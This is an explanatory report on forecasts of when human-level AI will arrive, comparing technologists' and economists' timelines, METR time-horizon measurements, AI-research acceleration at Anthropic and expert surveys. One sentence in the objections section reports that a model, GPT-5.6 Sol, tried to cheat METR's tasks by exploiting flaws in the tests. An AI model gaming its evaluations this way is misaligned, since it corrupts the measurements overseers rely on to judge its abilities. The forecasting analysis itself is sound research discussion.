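# When human-level AI will arrive, and why technologists and economists disagree

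## The question, the two camps and the terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do essentially every intellectual task a human can. Investors, governments and AI companies plan around forecasts of when AGI will arrive and how much it will change the economy, but these forecasts differ widely. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Six months earlier, the median expert on a large standing panel had put AGI at about 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap exists partly because the two groups disagree about the technology and partly because they were forecasting different events.

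By December 2026, AI systems were already very strong at certain kinds of work, but GDP and employment had barely moved in response. AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by September (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). That month it also appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. In software, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found in May that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about three hours.

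### Capability, deployment and output

Someone who asks when human-level AI will arrive may be asking when such a system will first exist, perhaps only inside the company that built it, when firms and households will use such systems widely, or when that use will show up in output, wages and jobs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, treat these as separate stages and observe that computer scientists typically forecast capability while economists typically forecast economic change. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

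Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push economic growth to something like 10–15% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. Yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, and offer 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Better models would do little to close this gap, because Moll and Imas already accept that the models will be impressive but doubt that firms and markets will turn those capabilities into such fast growth.

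The time between the stages is uncertain. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector rose only two to four decades after the first installations. Sarma and colleagues cite that history but warn against relying on it, because software spreads through the internet almost at once, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment. Still, there were clear gaps between the stages in 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and the effects on jobs and productivity were small so far.

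### What the forecasts are forecasts of

AGI has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition can change the predicted arrival date by decades. Sarma and colleagues list eight in current use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which work counts or how much is "most". Another definition compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% on this test and GPT-5 scored 57%. "Transformative AI" means AI that has changed society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, regardless of its specific abilities.

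Four definitions matter most here. The first, AI that can do all intellectual tasks, must be made more precise before anyone can forecast it, and the Forecasting Research Institute has defined it about as precisely as anyone. Two others come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted in the autumn of 2023. The fourth covers only AI research.

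| Term | What has to be true | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 (50% chance) |
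| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 (50% chance) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI | 2027 (likely) |

The Superhuman AI Researcher is by far the narrowest target, since a system could meet it without being able to run a law firm or wire a house. That explains only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. Lifland and colleagues also forecast a broader system, one better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. As written, that bar is at least as high as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, yet the panel's median expert gives AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it comes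 this century. A large disagreement therefore remains when the definitions roughly match.

The 69 years between high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour are harder to explain, since both dates come from the same survey. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they ought to be able to do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Respondents who were asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured firms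 actually replacing their staff, although both questions told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the wording of the question rules out. It seems safest to treat 2047 and 2116 as two answers to nearly the same question, and not to rely on either as a precise date.

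Forecasts may not be comparable even when they use the same label. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for "human-level machine intelligence" is 2030, with the term defined as AI better than humans at every cognitive task. That definition leaves out physical work, and the respondents had chosen to enter a forecasting exercise about AI. An older survey used "high-level machine intelligence" for a still easier standard, machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human.

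### How to read a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will exist. A good one spreads probability over many years. The single date in headlines is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, but the spread matters as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so the middle half of the probability covers 26 years.

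Those figures are also conditional. The institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming that this happens. If both answers came from one person, that person would put the chance of AGI by 2039 at a quarter of 80%, or 20%, and the chance by 2050 at 40%. AGI would become more likely than not in the late 2050s. The two medians come from separate questions, so this calculation is only a guide. Lifland and colleagues make a less obvious assumption, that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development. A reader who expects governments to impose one would need to move their dates later.

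The most likely single year, or mode, can also differ from the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and many readers took its title for the date the authors expected. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as happens here because AI cannot arrive before today but might take fifty years.

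A group forecast depends on how the answers are combined and how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a curve to each researcher's answers, and averaged the curves. The averaged curve crosses 50% in 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute instead reports the median panellist's forecast, which a few extreme answers barely change. Wording also has a large effect. In the 2023 survey, half of the researchers were asked for the year by which the probability of machine intelligence would reach a given level, and half were asked for the probability by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away for the group naming years and 34 years away for the group giving probabilities.

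### How forecasters arrive at their dates

Surveys are one of several forecasting methods. The RAND review is a useful guide to the others, although language models drafted most of its text, which the human authors then revised and checked against the sources. Sarma and colleagues credit surveys with capturing what people close to the technology believe. But AI researchers have no track record on this question, and limited data suggest that past predictions had some tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made.

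Forecasting platforms pool many people's guesses and score them for accuracy. On Metaculus, one such platform, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These dates are probably too early for AGI in the full sense, because platforms need criteria that somebody can check, and such criteria tend to be easier to meet.

In another family of models, forecasters estimate how much computation the human brain performs, then project when developers will be able to afford a comparable amount. The best-known version, Ajeya Cotra's from 2020, gave a median of around 2050, and later analyses with updated trends gave about 2030. But estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in them shift the forecast by decades.

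Another way to forecast, without reference to the brain, is to extend a measured trend. METR tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Extending this trend relies on data, but it cannot predict a plateau or a breakthrough, and nobody knows exactly how a longer time horizon relates to general intelligence. Some observers instead infer high expectations from the more than $300 billion a year that the largest technology firms are spending on AI infrastructure. But several of these firms also publish the boldest forecasts, and a firm may spend heavily only because it fears that a rival will reach human-level AI first.

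Nearly all of these methods now give earlier dates than before. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the evidence, but it does so only to the extent that the methods are independent, and survey respondents, platform users and modellers all watch the same model releases.

### Growth arithmetic

Forecasts about the economy come as annual growth rates, which are easy to misjudge. If income grows at a rate *g* for *T* years, it ends up (1 + *g*)^*T* times as large. At 2% a year, roughly the current rate in advanced economies, income doubles in 35 years. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise in 15 years requires 16.6%.

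| Annual growth | Years to double | Multiple after 15 years | Multiple after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,600 |

Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. They suspect that most people would arrive at lower rates this way. Even a "cautious" forecast of 4–5% would more than double the present rate. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling income within 15 years requires a higher rate, about 6% a year, for the remaining ten. "Explosive growth" usually means growth about ten times faster than today's, or around 20% a year, which would double income in less than four years.

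### Technologists and economists

"Technologists" here are people who build AI or forecast it mainly from technical trends. "Cautious economists" are economists who expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual economic growth over the next decade or two. Both terms describe tendencies, and many people fit neither.

Sarma and colleagues instead sort opinion into three groups. "Scaling maximalists" expect larger versions of current systems, helped by AI-assisted research, to reach AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think that deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, needs substantial new ideas first. "Economic skeptics" doubt that AGI would transform the economy quickly, whenever it comes, so a person can be both an economic skeptic and a scaling maximalist. Moll and Imas come close to that combination. Economists also work on these questions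 with AI companies. Charles Jones and Anton Korinek, for example, co-wrote *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a note from Anthropic on whether the dispute is mainly about how fast capabilities will improve or about how they will carry over into the economy.

Doubts about early dates are just as easy to find among people who work on AI. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argues that language models like today's cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan. In 2024 he expected human-level AI to take several years if not a decade, and possibly far longer. The scientist Gary Marcus is even more sceptical about how far deep learning can go. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI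 progress?* contrasts him with Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the 2027 date, whose median forecast for AGI was then around 2031.

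## Why many technologists expect human-level AI within a few years

The argument for early dates is that AI will speed up its own development. AI companies keep adding computing power and finding better algorithms, which makes their systems more capable. Once the systems are capable enough, they start to do some of the research that produces their successors. Research then goes faster, and each new system can do a larger share of it, so progress accelerates. Anyone who accepts this argument should expect AI to match human experts much sooner than it would at past rates of progress. For years, the claims that AI would do this research and that progress would accelerate as a result were mostly conjecture, but by November 2026 many technologists thought they could see both happening at Anthropic.

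### Computing power, algorithms and capability

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and about 67 times as many, 2 × 10^25, to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Better algorithms add to the effect of this increase because they get the same performance from less computation. Forecasters combine the two in a quantity called "effective compute", which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better methods. A company with ten times the computing power and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

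Capability has risen along with these inputs, and recently it has risen faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted held-back data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning was a new technique, so this acceleration is not evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

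### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend that forecasters cite most often is METR's time horizon. METR first times people on the same tasks it gives AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as a four-hour task.

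METR then runs each AI system six times on every task. Automatic tests score the results, and human reviewers look for cheating. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to describe how quickly it falls. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for a task and *β* sets how steeply success drops. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Solving for a probability of 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

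A system with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

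Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and estimates how long the horizons take to double. The estimate depends on the starting year. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which covers 228 tasks, the doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

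### Extending the trend

In May 2026 METR's 80% horizon for the preview of Mythos was about 3.1 hours. To reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to double about 9.3 times. At four months per doubling, that would happen in mid-2029. At seven months it would happen in late 2031, and at the 89-day rate in August 2028.

By the autumn, these dates already no longer matched the newest models. METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November. Others have estimated recent horizons indirectly, from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses this method to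 estimate that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam thinks this figure is far too high. OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs in their own research, and he calculates that OpenAI's data imply an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes.

| Starting point (80% success) | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
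| 3.1 hours, May 2026 (METR's tasks) | 9.3 | mid-2029 | late 2031 |
| 26.7 hours, September 2026 (estimate from ECI) | 6.2 | autumn 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 12 minutes, autumn 2026 (work inside OpenAI) | 13.3 | early 2031 | mid-2034 |

The starting horizons in the second and third rows differ by a factor of 133, but with a doubling time of four months, the end dates differ by less than two and a half years. Because the growth is exponential, an error in the doubling time can shift the end date as much as a very large error in today's horizon.

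### The AI Futures Model

A straight extrapolation leaves out the effect of AI on the speed of research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, built its AI Futures Model to include this effect. The model projects the growth of effective compute and estimates how much each milestone requires. In the model, as AI takes over more of the research, effective compute grows faster and the later milestones arrive sooner.

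The first milestone is the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which must pass a similar test for the whole research staff, so it has to be good at choosing what to study as well as at writing code.

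At first the model used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. By August 2026 the forecasters preferred a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolated the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the forecasters found mildly encouraging.

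### How the forecasts moved

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. By December, when the same team published the AI Futures Model, it had pushed its forecasts later. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder milestone alone was late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

The forecasts reversed direction in April 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030. METR's new tasks showed a faster trend, and the latest models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut rests more on judgement than on measurement, but it lowers the required horizon by only 1.6 doublings.

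In August the medians moved a little closer again, to November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland, assuming companies go as fast as the technology allows. Lifland still gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. The forecasters judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months later, they all expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

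### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's 5 November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), did more than anything else to change their minds. METR investigated whether Anthropic was making progress faster than before, and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

 

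Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

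Few people had expected so much acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

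Cotra explains that doubling the pace of progress takes more than doubling researchers' productivity. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, which researchers improve, and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast to double the total rate. It has to grow 2.5 times as fast if it used to grow twice as fast as training compute, and 3 times as fast if the two grew equally fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

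Research also needs computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that research output rises with the square root of each. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast with the same experimental compute then takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises her estimate to about ten times as much labour. Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, a roughly twelvefold speed-up. But Cotra's estimate depends heavily on her simple model of research, and she says that substantially more or less is plausible.

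### What the estimate implies for dates

Lifland and colleagues then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. One method extrapolates "research taste", roughly the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from them.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
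| Extend the changing shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that software progress can sustain its own acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

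Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates may be too late. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use the same data from Anthropic. The February date deserves particular caution because the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched a result that was very unlikely under their model, and they are still trying to work out why the model was wrong. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

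In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks it much more likely that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more likely that a runaway acceleration will follow. For progress to keep accelerating without more computing power, better AI must supply much more research labour, the extra labour must get more research done, and the research must produce better AI. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first step is now much stronger. He is less sure about the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later, and some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs. Even without a runaway acceleration, he expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times faster.

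### What the laboratories and other forecasters expect

The heads of AI companies were predicting early dates well before METR's report. By April 2025, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In January 2025, Amodei had said AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. These targets are looser than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI.

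In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. OpenAI's staff still choose the research priorities and judge the results. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI could greatly speed up the development of new AI as early as 2027, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

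*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents used inside OpenAI complete without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) called it a substantial advance on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

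Forecasters outside the laboratories have also moved their dates earlier. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Superhuman AI is a higher bar than human-level AI, so this is a bolder forecast than predicting human-level AI by the same date.

### Objections and replies

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. The benchmark trend is public, but METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are redacted. Those reasons matter because a speed-up from another source might not lead to further speed-ups. Before METR's report, Todd had pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump in performance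 with Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not keep repeating.

Mowshowitz replies that METR could publish only part of the evidence, and that the full case is probably stronger. METR kept the right to disclose when its findings depended on redacted material. But it says that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The public evidence that Anthropic has sped up is stronger than the public evidence that AI is the main cause.

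Staff surveys are also weak evidence. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI at work, they typically reported that it made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing. One METR experiment measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR (2026) thinks such figures are probably too low, because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

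Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reply that exaggeration does little to distort a trend if its amount stays constant. In surveys of Anthropic staff, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the uplift minus 1 doubled more than three times. The reply fails if staff have exaggerated more as the tools improved. METR's benchmark estimate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on self-reported productivity.

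A third difficulty is that nobody knows what time horizon would make an AI as useful as a researcher. The AI Futures forecasters concede this, and even doubt that any finite horizon would be enough. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and its human testers lack the background knowledge of people who do the work every day. Some doublings of the horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests (METR, 2026).

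Some of these errors would delay the forecasts only slightly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the faster rate, an error of 2.3 times would delay the forecasts by about five months. Naam's objection is more serious. He finds that, for the same models, METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by only five doublings, or 20 months, if both horizons grew equally fast. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply, and slower growth could delay the dates by many years. Critics have suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, or that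 some internal tasks may be impossible.

METR's November update gives Naam some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI kept improving exponentially on some tasks but did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A Superhuman AI Researcher would need the same kind of judgement to choose good research directions.

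Finally, company leaders have money at stake. METR's report appeared as Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share offering ever (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and investors may pay more for a company that seems close to automating its own research. Yet Anthropic's public estimate was, if anything, low. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, the figure was just below two, and Anthropic acknowledged that it might be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. METR took no payment for its assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, and the forecasters who moved their dates to 2027 don't work for AI companies. But they rely on data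 from a company that decides what outsiders may publish.

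## Why other researchers and forecasters expect it to take decades

Many researchers and forecasters expect human-level AI in the 2040s or later. Some think AI is much further from doing whole jobs than one would guess from its test scores. Others doubt that automating AI research would speed up progress enough to bring the rest of human-level AI within a few years. Forecasters who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 mostly expect the rest to follow soon afterwards, because they think automated researchers would quickly develop whatever abilities today's systems lack.

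### The expert panel's forecast

The most carefully defined of the late forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, people with a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. In the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

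The panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that met the standard in all of them except diplomacy would not count. Some panellists may therefore expect AI to do most office work long before 2050 and still give a late date.

The answer depends on opinion as well as technology, because the question is when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks the panel will argue about it until 2040, should answer 2040. The panel could also agree too early, if a system impressed it before anyone had checked the more obscure occupations. These effects probably shift the answer by a few years at most, so the wording cannot explain much of the gap between 2050 and the technologists' dates.

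At least one of the panel's short-range forecasts was almost certainly too low. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR measured the preview of Mythos at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates tend to be too late, though underestimating one trend doesn't refute a forecast for 2050.

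The forecast also predates METR's report on Anthropic by six months. Mowshowitz recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many people reconsidered their timelines after that report. Some LEAP panellists would presumably answer differently now, though nobody knows how far the median would move.

### The error in the panel's first report

LEAP's first report, in November 2025, contained a mistake that shows how easy it is to misinterpret questions about a panel's future opinion. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid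 progress rather than a predicted share of the panel.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability, as Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. If an election model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 70% or 90% rather than 55%. Similarly, a panellist who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario answers "30%" whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that prediction.

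Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended the use of probabilities, replying to Bouchard that asking people to predict the panel's view draws on the wisdom of crowds and lets the institute reward accurate answers. Another critic, who writes as titotal, also pressed the point, and by 2 December the institute had corrected the report. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question in wave 8 doesn't have this flaw, because a majority either agrees or doesn't, so the 80% is a genuine probability.

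Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less had no lower option, and the descriptions may have raised their expectations. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, replied that the wording "best matching" covers anything slower. Murphy added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The scenarios have since become harder to apply, because AI can be ahead of one in some fields and behind it in others. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

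### Surveys of AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys, which Grace and colleagues run, are now mainly useful as history. In 2016, AI researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023.

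The 69-year gap between the forecasts of 2047 and 2116 suggests that many respondents had no settled view of when machines would match people. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys. Changing "tasks" to "occupations", along with the surrounding questions, moved the forecast five times as far as it had moved in the eventful year before the 2023 survey. These answers are decent evidence that AI researchers in 2023 were very uncertain and mostly did not expect full human-level AI within a few years, but poor evidence for any particular decade.

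Some of the reasons behind the late dates also look weaker now. When respondents named the jobs likely to be automated last, they most often chose computer and mathematical work (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Software and mathematics have since been among the fields where AI advanced fastest. The same survey had put the solution of a Millennium Prize problem 27 years away.

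A larger survey found AI researchers divided in mid-2024 over whether AGI is inevitable, but it offers almost no evidence of when they expect it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 4,260 AI researchers, of whom 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. The question didn't define AGI or give a date, so a researcher who expects AGI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2130 could both have agreed. The survey came out in March 2026, but the answers date from June and July 2024, before the first reasoning models. About 4% of the people invited gave a usable answer, and 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

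Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of this kind may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. If so, the true average forecast would be later than the published one. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future. In their view, the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people one step away, and a single combined forecast hides that uncertainty.

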